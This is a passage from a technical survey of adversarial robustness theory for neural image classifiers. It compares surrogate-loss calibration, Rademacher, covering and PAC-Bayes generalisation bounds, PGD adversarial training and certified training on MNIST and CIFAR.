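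An input whose two labels are equally likely shows why. If the score lies within $\varepsilon$ of zero, an attack causes an error whichever label is correct, so the expected robust error is 1. If the score is further from zero, the expected robust error is 1/2. But for a convex loss $\phi$, the expected loss $\frac12\phi(t)+\frac12\phi(-t)$ is never below $\phi(0)$, so a score of zero is always a minimiser, even though the robust error is highest there. Khim and Loh's robust hinge loss is convex and has this defect. The adversarial ramp loss avoids it at such an input, because its expected value is 1 near the boundary and falls to 1/2 far from it. Bao and colleagues give an example with perturbations of size 0.1. The best linear classifier under a shifted ramp loss left 1.2% of the points within reach of the boundary, compared with 10.4% under a shifted hinge loss, although the hinge classifier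 made fewer ordinary errors.

Convex losses can be calibrated if the data satisfy Massart's noise condition, which keeps the probability of each label away from one half. However, calibration does not always imply consistency. Bao and colleagues first stated that it does, but withdrew the claim in a corrigendum after other researchers found a counterexample. For restricted classes such as linear classifiers, the implication needs a further technical condition that can fail. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) also concludes that many commonly used losses have no such guarantee. Its positive results for several families of losses rely on realisability assumptions, which typically require the class to contain a classifier with no robust error. Bao and colleagues also reviewed the convex upper bounds proposed for deep networks, including Khim and Loh's. They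 found only one earlier paper that had asked whether minimising such objectives also minimises the robust error rate, and it gave a negative answer for a family of convex losses.

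## Bounds on the adversarial loss itself

To prove that the robust generalisation gap goes to zero as the sample grows, one has to bound the complexity of the adversarial losses without replacing them with surrogates. A complexity bound only has to limit how much the maximum varies from one network to another, so it does not require computing the losses. Awasthi and colleagues point out that even checking whether a given network is robust at a given input is NP-hard. The proofs for deep networks use the fact that if two functions are close at every allowed input, their maxima are also close, even if they occur at different inputs.

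### One hidden layer

Awasthi and colleagues first extend the linear analysis to a single ReLU unit. Because the ReLU never decreases, the input that makes $w\cdot x'$ smallest also makes $\mathrm{relu}(w\cdot x')$ smallest. For the label $+1$, the attacked output is therefore $\mathrm{relu}(w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_q)$. With several hidden units, the same perturbation changes the input to every unit, so this formula no longer applies.

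For networks with one hidden layer of $h_1$ units, they give two upper bounds on the adversarial Rademacher complexity, both for binary classification. One holds for any Lipschitz activation. As Xiao and colleagues quote it, this bound is of order

$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\sqrt{h_1d\,\log n}\;M_1M_2}{\sqrt n},$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ limit the norms of the two layers. The other bound depends on the data through an "adversarial growth function", named after the growth function, which counts the ways a class can label a sample.

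The factor $\sqrt{h_1d}$ is the square root of the number of first-layer weights. For MNIST with 100 hidden units it is 280, which exceeds $\sqrt n=245$, so the bound is useful only if the norms are small.

Xiao and colleagues say the method is restricted to one hidden layer because it needs a closed form for the worst perturbation. Deeper networks have no tractable closed form. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a network with arbitrary Lipschitz activations generally has no closed form even with one hidden layer. The factor $\sqrt{h_1d\log n}$ seems to come from covering the weights, and that kind of argument turned out to work at any depth.

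### A grid of perturbations

Mustafa and colleagues handle deep networks by approximating both the set of perturbations and the class of functions. Their main assumption is that the loss is $\lambda$-Lipschitz in the perturbation, meaning that moving the perturbation by a distance $t$ changes the loss by at most $\lambda t$.

To approximate the adversarial losses to accuracy $\zeta$, we choose a finite grid of perturbations such that every allowed perturbation lies within $\zeta/(2\lambda)$ of a grid point. For any network, the largest loss on the grid is then at most $\zeta/2$ below the adversarial loss. If the losses of two networks differ by at most $\zeta/2$ at every grid point, so do their largest losses on the grid, and their adversarial losses therefore differ by at most $\zeta$.

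We can therefore pair every training input with every grid perturbation and apply an ordinary covering bound to this extended sample. The extended sample does not depend on the network, so the usual layer-by-layer argument works again.

With 784 pixels and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the extended sample needs a grid of ten values per pixel to come within 0.01 of every allowed perturbation, or $10^{784}$ perturbations for each image. But the covering bounds that Mustafa and colleagues use grow only with the logarithm of the sample size, and the complexity grows with the square root of that logarithm. For 60,000 images, extending the sample raises this square root from 3.3 to about 43.

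For attacks with $p=\infty$ and the ramp loss of width $\gamma$, their Corollary 5.15 bounds the robust generalisation gap by the usual confidence term plus a term of order

$$\frac{l\,\sqrt d\,(B+\varepsilon\sqrt d)}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^ls_j\Big)\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^l\frac{M_j^2}{s_j^2}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $M_j$ limits the Frobenius norm of layer $j$ and $s_j$ its spectral norm, except that $s_l$ limits the largest Euclidean norm of a row in the last layer. The proof also needs a limit on the 1-norms of the first layer's rows, but this limit and the widths of the layers appear only inside logarithms.

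The factor of $\sqrt d$ beside $\varepsilon$ comes from the Euclidean length of the attack and disappears for $p=2$. The other factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the number of grid points and remains. It makes the bound looser than necessary for linear classifiers, where a formula gives the worst perturbation without a grid. For these classifiers with $p=\infty$, Mustafa and colleagues obtain a dependence of order $d$, compared with $\sqrt d$ in the earlier bounds.

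The method of Mustafa and colleagues also covers attacks outside the usual threat model, which limits the change to each pixel to a small $\varepsilon$. Rotating an image by a small angle can change individual pixels by as much as 1. Mustafa and colleagues describe rotations and shears by a $2\times2$ matrix, so the grid has only four dimensions and the bound depends on the number of pixels only through logarithms. They present this as the first adversarial generalisation bound for anything other than additive perturbations.

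They also emphasise that their bound grows only logarithmically with the number of classes $K$. However, the Frobenius norm of the last layer can add a further dependence on $K$, as the norms in Yin and colleagues' Theorem 8 can.

Another theorem gives a faster rate for a smoothed version of the ramp loss. If a network's robust empirical risk is exactly zero, the bound on its robust population risk falls like $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, instead of $1/\sqrt n$. One can confirm this condition by finding that an upper surrogate averages zero on the training set, but not by running PGD.

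### The intermediate adversarial example

Xiao and colleagues avoid the grid. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the losses of two networks, and $\tilde h_1$ and $\tilde h_2$ the corresponding adversarial losses. Their Lemma 5 states that for every example $(x,y)$ there is an allowed input $\bar x$ such that

$$|\tilde h_1(x,y)-\tilde h_2(x,y)|\le|h_1(\bar x,y)-h_2(\bar x,y)|.$$

They call $\bar x$ an intermediate adversarial example. With it, they can compare the two networks at the same input, even though each network has its own worst input.

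For the proof, let $x_1^*$ and $x_2^*$ be the worst allowed inputs for the two networks. They exist because the losses are continuous and the allowed region is compact. Suppose that $\tilde h_1$ is at least as large as $\tilde h_2$ at this example. Since $x_2^*$ is the worst input for the second network, $h_2(x_2^*,y)\ge h_2(x_1^*,y)$, and hence

$$0\le\tilde h_1(x,y)-\tilde h_2(x,y)=h_1(x_1^*,y)-h_2(x_2^*,y)\le h_1(x_1^*,y)-h_2(x_1^*,y).$$

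So $\bar x=x_1^*$ works. If $\tilde h_2$ is larger, the same argument gives $\bar x=x_2^*$.

The lemma does not require the two attacked inputs to be close together. Gao and Wang's proof did, which is why they assumed a lower bound on the gradient. In the earlier example where a tiny change in $\eta$ reverses the FGSM step, the worst input is 0.1 for both networks, and their outputs there differ by only 0.0002. The lemma fails for FGSM because the proof relies on $x_2^*$ being at least as harmful to the second network as any other allowed input, and an input chosen by FGSM may not be.

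The first lemma of Mustafa and colleagues states the same fact in another form, since the difference between two maxima is at most the largest difference between the functions. Lemma 5 adds that $\bar x$ can be one of the two worst inputs, but the rest of the proof uses only that $\bar x$ is allowed. The two methods differ after this step.

### Covering the weights

The point $\bar x$ depends on the weights of every layer in both networks, so there is still no fixed sample on which to cover the layers' outputs. Xiao and colleagues instead approximate the weight matrices, which do not depend on any input.

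Take attacks with $p=2$ and activations with Lipschitz constant 1 that map 0 to 0. For each layer $j$, choose a finite set of matrices such that every matrix with Frobenius norm at most $M_j$ lies within $\zeta_j$ of one of them. Given a network $f$ with weights $W_1,\dots,W_l$, replace each $W_j$ with a matrix from layer $j$'s set that lies within $\zeta_j$ of it, and call the resulting network $f^c$.

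To compare the two at $\bar x$, replace one layer at a time. When layer $j$ changes, the layers below it already have their new weights, so the old and new versions of layer $j$ receive the same input. The norm of that input is at most $(B+\varepsilon)M_1\cdots M_{j-1}$. Replacing the matrix changes the layer's output by at most $\zeta_j$ times this norm, and the layers above can magnify the change by at most $M_{j+1}\cdots M_l$. Adding up the $l$ replacements gives

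$$|f(\bar x)-f^c(\bar x)|\le(B+\varepsilon)\Big(\prod_{k=1}^lM_k\Big)\sum_{j=1}^l\frac{\zeta_j}{M_j}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on where $\bar x$ lies. Together with Lemma 5, it bounds the difference between the two networks' adversarial losses, up to a factor of the loss's Lipschitz constant.

If layer $j$ has $h_j$ outputs and $h_{j-1}$ inputs, at most $(3M_j/\zeta_j)^{h_jh_{j-1}}$ matrices are enough to cover it. The logarithm of the total number of networks is therefore proportional to the number of weights, $N=\sum_jh_jh_{j-1}$, up to a logarithmic factor. This step loses precision because a covering of weights has to separate two very different matrices even if they act alike on the sample, whereas a covering of outputs can treat them as one.

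Dudley's integral, a standard way to turn covering numbers at all accuracies into a bound on Rademacher complexity, then gives Theorem 7 of Xiao and colleagues:

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde\ell_{\mathcal F})\le\frac{24L}{\sqrt n}\,\max\big\{1,d^{\,1/2-1/p}\big\}\,(B_p+\varepsilon)\,\sqrt{N\log(3l)}\;\prod_{j=1}^lM_j,$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and $B_p$ is the largest $p$-norm of a training input. (The last step of the printed proof loses a factor of 2. The proof also overestimates the diameter of the class by a factor of 2, so the constant 24 is still safe.)

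If no layer has more than $h$ inputs or outputs, $N$ is at most $lh^2$. For $p\le2$, the bound is then of order

$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}\,\prod_{j=1}^lM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

The width $h$ includes the input dimension, so it is at least 784 for MNIST even if the hidden layers are narrow. With more than two classes and the ramp loss, the constant becomes $48/\gamma$. The bound has no separate factor for the number of classes $K$, but $K$ is the width of the last layer and so counts towards $N$.

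This theorem proves that, for fixed limits on the norms and a fixed architecture, the robust generalisation gap goes to zero as the sample grows. The surrogate theorems cannot prove this.

### The lower bound

Theorem 9 of Xiao and colleagues gives a lower bound on the complexity of the attacked margins, before any loss is applied. For some activation function and some dataset, it is at least a constant times

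$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\prod_{j=1}^lM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

Like Yin and colleagues' Theorem 6, it follows from the fact that the network class contains linear classifiers. Here the activation is the identity, the first layer computes a single number $w\cdot x$, and each later layer multiplies it by $M_j$. The weight vectors of these classifiers can therefore have any Euclidean norm up to $\prod_jM_j$.

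The upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of $h\sqrt{l\log l}$. The lower bound's construction uses only one unit per layer, so it cannot show whether extra units make the class more complex. Without an adversary, they need not. Golowich and colleagues' bound for the same Frobenius limits is of order $B\sqrt l\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$, which does not depend on the width $h$. Theorem 7 keeps the factor $h$ even when $\varepsilon=0$, so at least in that case the factor comes from the method of proof and not from the networks. The two theorems do not settle whether some dependence on width is unavoidable when $\varepsilon$ is positive.

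### Which bound came first

Xiao and colleagues describe their theorem as the first bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks. Their article, submitted in April 2023 and published in June 2026, does not cite Mustafa and colleagues, who claimed in July 2022 to give the first bounds for deep networks that apply directly to the adversarial loss.

The earlier paper states its result as a risk bound, and its general theorem contains a Dudley integral over the covering numbers of the adversarial losses. This integral bounds the adversarial Rademacher complexity, although the paper does not isolate that quantity. A bound of this kind was therefore in effect published four years before the 2026 article.

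Xiao, Sun and Luo, three of that article's four authors, had acknowledged this in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023), where they credit Mustafa and colleagues and a 2022 paper by Xiao with two different methods for computing the covering number of adversarial classes. Wu and Li also list the two lines of work together in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024). Publication dates may not show who had the idea first, since Mustafa and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Xiao and others on Rademacher complexity under attack.

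The two results do differ in content:

| | Mustafa and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | Losses on a grid of perturbations | Weight matrices |
| Attacks in the theorems for networks | $p=\infty$; rotations and shears | Any $p$-norm |
| Norms | Product of spectral norms, with ratios of Frobenius to spectral norms | Product of Frobenius norms |
| Explicit width | Logarithmic | $\sqrt N$, at most $h\sqrt l$ |
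| Explicit depth | $l$, and up to $\sqrt l$ more from the sum | About $\sqrt{l\log l}$ |
| Sample size | $1/\sqrt n$ times powers of $\log n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Constants | Unspecified | Explicit |

The choice of norm matters most for deep, dense networks. A $100\times100$ matrix of independent Gaussian weights with variance $1/100$ has a spectral norm of about 2 and a Frobenius norm of about 10. For five such layers, the product of the spectral norms is about 32 and the product of the Frobenius norms is about 100,000. The square root in the earlier bound adds a factor of about 11, which is small compared with the gap between these products. If every matrix has rank one, however, the two norms are equal, and the later bound has the milder dependence on depth.

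### One network through both formulas

Khim and Loh's tree-transform bound contains the product of the upper layers' infinity-operator norms $\alpha_j$ (their largest row 1-norms) instead of an explicit width factor. Xiao and colleagues also prove a version of their own bound for these norms (Theorem 8), which replaces each $M_j$ with $\alpha_j$ and drops the factor $\max\{1,d^{1/2-1/p}\}$. This allows the two methods to be compared under the same kind of constraint.

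Suppose a network for MNIST has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs and one output. Let every weight have absolute value 1/784 in the first layer and 1/100 in the other two. Then every row of each weight matrix has 1-norm 1, and the Frobenius norms of the matrices are 0.357, 1 and 0.1. Let $p=\infty$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\gamma=1$ and $n=60{,}000$. No pixel exceeds 1, so the Euclidean norm of an image is at most 28.

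The tree-transform formula gives a complexity of

$$\frac{(0.357\cdot28+0.1)\,(\sqrt{4\log2}+1)}{\sqrt{60{,}000}}\approx0.11.$$

The network has $N=78{,}400+10{,}000+100=88{,}500$ weights, so Theorem 8 gives

$$\frac{24\,(1+0.1)\sqrt{88{,}500\,\log9}}{\sqrt{60{,}000}}\approx47.5.$$

Theorem 7 gives the same number, because its extra factor of $\sqrt{784}=28$ exactly offsets the smaller product of Frobenius norms, 0.0357. The risk bound doubles these figures:

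| Bound | Contribution to the risk bound | Training term |
|---|---|---|
| Tree transform | 0.22 | Average transformed loss |
| Theorem 7 (Frobenius norms) | 95 | Robust empirical risk |
| Theorem 8 (row 1-norms) | 95 | Robust empirical risk |

Reducing the contribution of 95 to 1 would take about 540 million images.

The tree transform also gives the tighter bound on the robust generalisation gap, even after we add its slack. The transform lowers the margin by at most $\varepsilon$ times the product of the three row norms, which is 0.1. With $\gamma=1$, the slack in the loss is therefore at most 0.1 on every example, and the gap is at most 0.32 plus the confidence term. The bounds on the exact loss have no slack, so they eventually become tighter as the training set grows, but for this network that takes more than about 54 billion training images.

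This comparison depends on the norms being small. Tripling every weight multiplies the contributions in the table by 27, which makes even the tree-transform bound vacuous.

A different arrangement of the weights can also reverse the order. For a square layer of width $h$, $\alpha_j$ can range from $M_j/\sqrt h$ to $\sqrt h\,M_j$. It reaches the upper limit when a single row contains all the weight, spread evenly. The tree transform can then introduce a factor of $\sqrt h$ in every upper layer, whereas the number of weights enters Theorem 7 only once.

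Suppose the first layer above is followed by three hidden layers of 100 units and an output layer. Each of these four layers has a single non-zero row of 100 weights equal to 0.1, and has $M_j=1$ and $\alpha_j=10$. The tree transform now contributes about 2,800, and Theorem 7 about 1,200. With one fewer hidden layer, the tree transform still gives the smaller value. All of these values are far above 1, so Theorem 7's advantage at greater depth has no practical use here.

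### A PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes arguments give a bound that is often smaller than either of the covering bounds. Farnia and colleagues used them for specific attacks, but needed a lower bound on the loss gradient. Xiao and colleagues (2023) removed this assumption by working with the exact worst-case margin. This works because a small change in the weights that barely affects the margin at every allowed input also barely affects the smallest margin.

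For ReLU networks with at most $h$ units per layer and attacks with $p=2$, the robust error rate on new data is at most the fraction of training examples whose attacked margin is $\gamma$ or less, plus a term of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\,l^2h\log(lh)\,\prod_js_j^2\,\sum_j\frac{M_j^2}{s_j^2}+\log\frac{ln}{\delta}}{\gamma^2n}}.$$

This is the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro with $B$ replaced by $B+\varepsilon$, and it no longer contains the factor $\varepsilon/\kappa$. For other attack norms, $B$ becomes the largest $p$-norm of an input, and $B+\varepsilon$ gains a factor of $\max\{1,d^{1/2-1/p}\}$.

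The norms enter as in Mustafa and colleagues' bound, but a factor of about $\sqrt h$ replaces the $\sqrt d$ that came from the grid. Compared with Theorem 7, the explicit dependence on width falls from $h$ to roughly $\sqrt h$, and spectral norms replace most of the Frobenius norms. For the equal-weights network with two hidden layers, the main term is at most 0.56 without its unspecified constant, compared with 1.98 for Theorem 7 without the 24. Since the adversary changes the PAC-Bayes formula so little, Xiao and colleagues argue that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds were mathematical artefacts and do not explain poor robust generalisation. They suggest that differences in the trained weights are a more likely cause.

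Wu and Li later proposed a surrogate that adds a penalty on the network's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs) to the clean loss, and they bounded its Rademacher complexity. Unlike the semidefinite surrogate, it is easy to minimise directly, so the theorem applies to the same loss that is used in training. They call it an approximate upper bound because it rests on a first-order approximation, and it can fall below the adversarial loss. In the earlier example with narrow dips beside the data points, the Jacobian is zero at every clean input, so the surrogate equals the clean loss and misses every dip, as FGSM does.

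## The surrogate bounds and adversarial training in practice

Most people who train robust networks use PGD adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the perturbations an attack finds, rather than an upper surrogate or the exact adversarial loss. The risk bounds of Khim and Loh and of Yin and colleagues still hold for the resulting networks, but the training term in each bound can be close to 1 even when PGD can rarely fool the network.

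### PGD training step by step

PGD training alternates between attacking the current network and updating its weights $\theta$. For attacks with $p=\infty$, one update works as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. For each example $(x,y)$, choose a random starting point $x^0$ with every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its value in $x$.
3. Repeat the attack step $N$ times:
$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big).$$
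The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value.
4. Hold the final points $x^N$ fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to $\theta$.
5. Move $\theta$ a short distance against this gradient, then return to the first step.

Xiao and colleagues trained with $\varepsilon=8/255$, $\alpha=2/255$ and $N=20$. Each update then takes about 21 forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

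The fourth step treats the perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem would justify this if the loss were smooth and $x^N$ were the only allowed input that maximises it, because the gradient of the maximum would then equal the gradient of the loss at $x^N$. But PGD guarantees only that $x^N$ is an allowed input.

For the network that computes $|x|$, at $x=0.03$ with label $+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, FGSM raises the margin. PGD, starting from 0.05 with steps of 0.02, moves to 0.03, 0.01 and $-0.01$, then alternates between the last two points. It ends with a margin of 0.01, close to the true worst case of 0.

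PGD can also miss the worst case completely. In the earlier example with a narrow dip beside each data point, the dip covers a fifth of the allowed region, and the score is flat everywhere else. If PGD starts at a random point outside the dip, the gradient is zero and it never moves. Five independent random starts all miss the dip about a third of the time.

The PGD training loss is therefore a lower bound on the robust empirical risk, whereas the tree and semidefinite bounds require an upper bound. This difference also affects training. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that a lower bound falls furthest below the true loss where the attack performs worst, so an optimiser may drift towards networks that are hard to attack without being robust. An upper bound overstates the loss of networks for which it is loose, so the optimiser tends to avoid them.

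Later attacks defeated early defences that trained against FGSM. PGD training has held up better. Raghunathan and colleagues cite an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, whose worst error against a range of attacks was 11% at $\varepsilon=0.3$.

### Upper bounds on PGD-trained networks

The true adversarial error of a network lies between the error that PGD finds and the certified upper bound, so the gap between the two limits how loose the upper surrogate can be. Raghunathan and colleagues measured this gap in their first paper, on MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 500 units. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, PGD caused an error of 11% on the network trained against PGD. The semidefinite certificate for the same network was far higher, and Raghunathan and colleagues describe such certificates as vacuous for networks not trained to minimise them.

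In their second paper, Raghunathan and colleagues compared their later semidefinite relaxation with two other certificates on 1,000 MNIST test images at $\varepsilon=0.1$. One is the gradient certificate that Yin and colleagues adapted. The other is a linear program (LP) that replaces each ReLU with a set of linear inequalities. The percentage for each certificate is the share of images it failed to certify.

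| What training minimised | Hidden layers | PGD error | Later semidefinite certificate | LP certificate | Gradient certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss plus gradient certificate | 1 | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| LP bound | 1 | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Clean loss and PGD loss | 3 | 9% | 18% | 100% | Not applicable |

The true robust error of the PGD-trained network on these images is thus between 9% and 18%. The later semidefinite certificate overestimates this error by at most 9 percentage points, while the LP certificate overestimates it by at least 82. Both certificates are for the same network, so the LP's failure does not indicate whether the network is vulnerable.

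The table also has a consequence for the tree transform, which Raghunathan and colleagues did not test. Suppose the input $u$ to a ReLU lies between $s$ and $t$, with $s<0<t$. The linear program requires the output $z$ to satisfy

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge u,\qquad z\le\frac{t\,(u-s)}{t-s}.$$

These inequalities keep $z$ between 0 and $t$, the same interval that interval bound propagation would pass on. The linear program also keeps some of the connection between $z$ and $u$, which is lost in interval propagation, so its bound is never looser. For $p=\infty$, interval propagation computes the tree transform.

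The tree transform would therefore certify essentially none of the 1,000 images either, assuming that the intermediate intervals pass through the ReLU, a step the printed formula leaves out. If the same is true of the training images, the average transformed loss in Khim and Loh's bound is close to 1 for any surrogate that is at least the 0-1 loss. The risk bound is then vacuous at every sample size, even though the PGD attack fails on 91% of the test images.

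Yin and colleagues' Theorem 8 does not cover this network, because the network has three hidden layers. For the PGD-trained network with one hidden layer, their surrogate has the same difficulty as the gradient certificate. Removing the dependence on the label can only make the surrogate looser.

The gradient certificate is loose because it bounds the slope over the whole input space, while a network may be flat only near realistic images. The linear program is loose only when some ReLUs switch on or off within the allowed region. On a typical input, about 20% of the hidden units switch in the LP-trained network, compared with 75% in the network trained on the gradient certificate.

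Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that the LP and semidefinite bounds can scale differently. Their example has $m$ ReLUs with $d$ inputs and random weights of $\pm1$, and the adversary maximises the sum of the outputs by perturbing the zero input with $\varepsilon=1$. The LP bound is at least $md/2$, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$. The semidefinite program constrains the units jointly, so it can exclude combinations of outputs that no single input produces.

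Some of the remaining gap between 9% and 18% may be real vulnerability. After the PGD attack, the average margin was 4.5 on the certified images and only 1.2 on the uncertified ones. Many of the uncertified images had margins near zero, so a stronger attack might succeed on them.

The tighter certificate requires solving a semidefinite program, which took around 25 minutes on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. A risk bound would require certifying the 60,000 MNIST training images, which would take nearly three years on that machine at one program per image.

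Raghunathan and colleagues report that Tjeng and Tedrake used mixed-integer programming, an exact verification method, to certify an error of 7.2% at $\varepsilon=0.1$ for a convolutional MNIST network trained against PGD. PGD training can therefore produce a network with a strong guarantee, even though the training loss provides none. On the network trained with the gradient certificate, however, the same method certified a weaker bound of 30% error, compared with 20% for the later semidefinite relaxation.

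The later 20% result also eases the doubt raised by the misprinted matrix in the first paper. It comes from a different relaxation, so it supports the original claim that no attack can push the network's error above 35%, whichever matrix was used to compute that figure.

### Certified training

Certified training makes the upper bound part of the objective. In their first paper, Raghunathan and colleagues minimise the clean loss plus a penalty proportional to the gradient certificate for each pair of classes. The hinge loss rises by no more than the margin falls, so for a binary network the clean hinge loss plus $\varepsilon\hat G$ is an upper surrogate, where $\hat G$ is the certified limit on the slope. With a smaller penalty weight, the objective may not be an upper surrogate, but the certificate remains valid after training.

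Their objective has 45 penalties, one for each pair of the ten MNIST classes, and computing each one requires the top eigenvector of a matrix. To save time, they picked one class at random for each update and computed only the nine penalties that involve it. They also gave more weight to the pairs that most often determined the certificate. This lowered both the certified error and the error under PGD.

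The network trained against PGD had an error of 11% under that attack, compared with 16% for the certified network, but only the certified network had a useful guarantee, which was that its error would not exceed 35% under any attack. The two networks trained with a penalty on the spectral or Frobenius norm did worse than both, with errors above 35% under PGD alone.

Kolter and Wong developed the LP-based alternative at about the same time. It solves a separate problem for each data point and extends to deeper networks. Raghunathan and colleagues report that it produced a four-layer convolutional MNIST network with a certified error of 5.7%.

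Certified training can make the first term of a surrogate risk bound small, because it reduces a closely related quantity. It also changes the weights, but the complexity term still contains large constants and products of norms.

Training changes how tight a relaxation is. In the table, the gradient certificate leaves 35% of images uncertified on the network trained with it and 93% on the LP-trained network. The LP certificate leaves 22% uncertified on the LP-trained network and 97% on the one trained with the gradient certificate. Training pushes each network towards the special cases in which its own bound works well, so a bound's tightness on arbitrary networks is a poor guide to its value in training.

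Gowal and colleagues' interval bounds are an extreme case, since they are loose on most networks but much tighter on networks trained with them. They are also fast enough to compute at every training update, unlike a relaxation that takes 25 minutes per image.

A network can be trained with a relaxation that takes little compute and then verified with a tighter one. In the multi-layer paper, Raghunathan and colleagues applied their later semidefinite certificate to the two certified networks without retraining them. The certified error fell from 35% to 20% for one and from 22% to 20% for the other.

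### Weight norms in adversarially trained networks

Bounds on the exact adversarial loss avoid this slack, but their complexity terms are enormous for networks of practical size. Xiao and colleagues still asked whether the norms in their theorem could help explain the robust generalisation gap. They trained 88 VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, some normally and some against PGD. The attack could change each pixel by up to $8/255$ and took 40 steps at test time.

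For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the errors were as follows.

| Training method | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Against PGD | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Against PGD | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained VGG-19 reached a robust test accuracy of only 21%, compared with 62% clean accuracy for the ordinary network.

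The norm term in these experiments is the product of the layers' Frobenius norms divided by a margin:

$$\frac1\gamma\prod_{j=1}^l\|W_j\|_F.$$

Xiao and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the fifth percentile of the training margins, using attacked images for the adversarially trained networks. On both datasets, the norm term was consistently larger after adversarial training, mainly because the weights were larger. The margins were also somewhat smaller.

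They explain the results by treating each gap as proportional to its Rademacher bound. Adversarial training raises the clean gap from 10.45 to 26.34 points, which they attribute to the larger norm term. Attacking the same trained network raises the gap again, to 58.90 points, which they attribute to the other factors in the adversarial bound, including $\varepsilon$.

The explanation for the second increase is weak. Almost all of the theoretical increase comes from the width $h$, which appears in the adversarial bound even when $\varepsilon=0$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so for a fully connected network with 19 layers, switching to the adversarial bound multiplies the result by more than 5,000, but the measured gap is only 2.2 times as large. Adding $\varepsilon=8/255$ to $B$ contributes only about 3% if the largest pixel value is 1.

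The link with the weight norms is more interesting, but the bound does not establish it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds exceed $10^9$ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10. The bound is vacuous, because dividing a norm term of $10^9$ by the square root of the training set size, 50,000, still leaves about 4.5 million, before any factor for width or depth.

A correlation with a vacuous bound can still identify a quantity worth studying. Here, larger norm terms and larger gaps tend to occur together across the two training methods. This correlation cannot show that the norms cause the gap, because adversarial training changes many other properties of a network. It also does not confirm the form of the theorem. VGG-19's norm term is several powers of ten larger than VGG-11's, but both networks' gaps stay below about 0.7, so the gap is clearly not proportional to the norm term across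 architectures.

Weight decay is a better test because it changes the weight norms directly, shrinking the weights at every update. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments on VGG-16 and VGG-19, it reduced both the product of norms and the robust generalisation gap. This supports regularisation more strongly than the comparison between training methods, although weight decay affects more than the product of norms.

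They then varied the strength of the decay on VGG-16 from 0.001 to 0.009. The robust gap was smallest at intermediate values, roughly from 0.003 to 0.007, but the training error kept rising. From 0.006 upwards, the fifth-percentile margin was negative. At 0.009, the gap disappeared because the network had learned nothing, and its training and test errors were both 90%, the same as random guessing with ten classes.

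Robust accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 0.0005, well below the values that minimised the gap. Stronger decay reduces robust accuracy on the training images by more than it narrows the gap. Even the smallest norm term Xiao and colleagues found in this range, about $6.0\times10^{12}$, was larger than the $1.9\times10^{12}$ of the ordinarily trained network. They suggest that networks with small norms may be unable to fit the attacked training images, so that training has to increase the weights, but they consider this a hypothesis that needs larger experiments.

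Other changes to training have helped more. According to Xiao and colleagues, improved methods from 2020 and 2021 reach about 80% robust accuracy on training images and 60% on test images. The gap is around 20 points, and the test accuracy is well above the 41% of their own VGG-19.

### Robust overfitting

The gap also changes during training. In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) trained networks against PGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). After about 100 epochs, robust accuracy kept rising on the training images but began to fall on the test images, a pattern called robust overfitting. They saw the same pattern when they continued training an ImageNet network for 50 epochs.

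In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that infinitely many networks can have arbitrarily small adversarial training error and still have good robust error on new data. Their construction requires good-quality data, well-separated classes and a small enough perturbation. If the target function is smooth enough, the number of parameters need only grow in proportion to the sample size.

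The separation of CIFAR-10 has been estimated at 0.212, much larger than the usual attack size of $8/255$, or about 0.031. But the theorem shows only that good networks exist, and training may not find them. Even the networks in the construction have a higher robust error than ordinary error on new data.

This limits what a uniform complexity bound can explain. If the bound's class includes the trained VGG-19, and PGD measures that network's robust errors accurately, no valid uniform bound on the gap can be smaller than about 0.59. The same class may include networks that fit the data equally well and generalise much better. A theory has to take the training algorithm into account to explain why training reaches one network and not another.

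### Stability of the training algorithm

Algorithmic stability measures how much the trained network depends on any single training example. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on every possible input by at most some fixed amount. The expected generalisation gap is then at most that amount. The proof does not need to cover networks that the algorithm would never produce.

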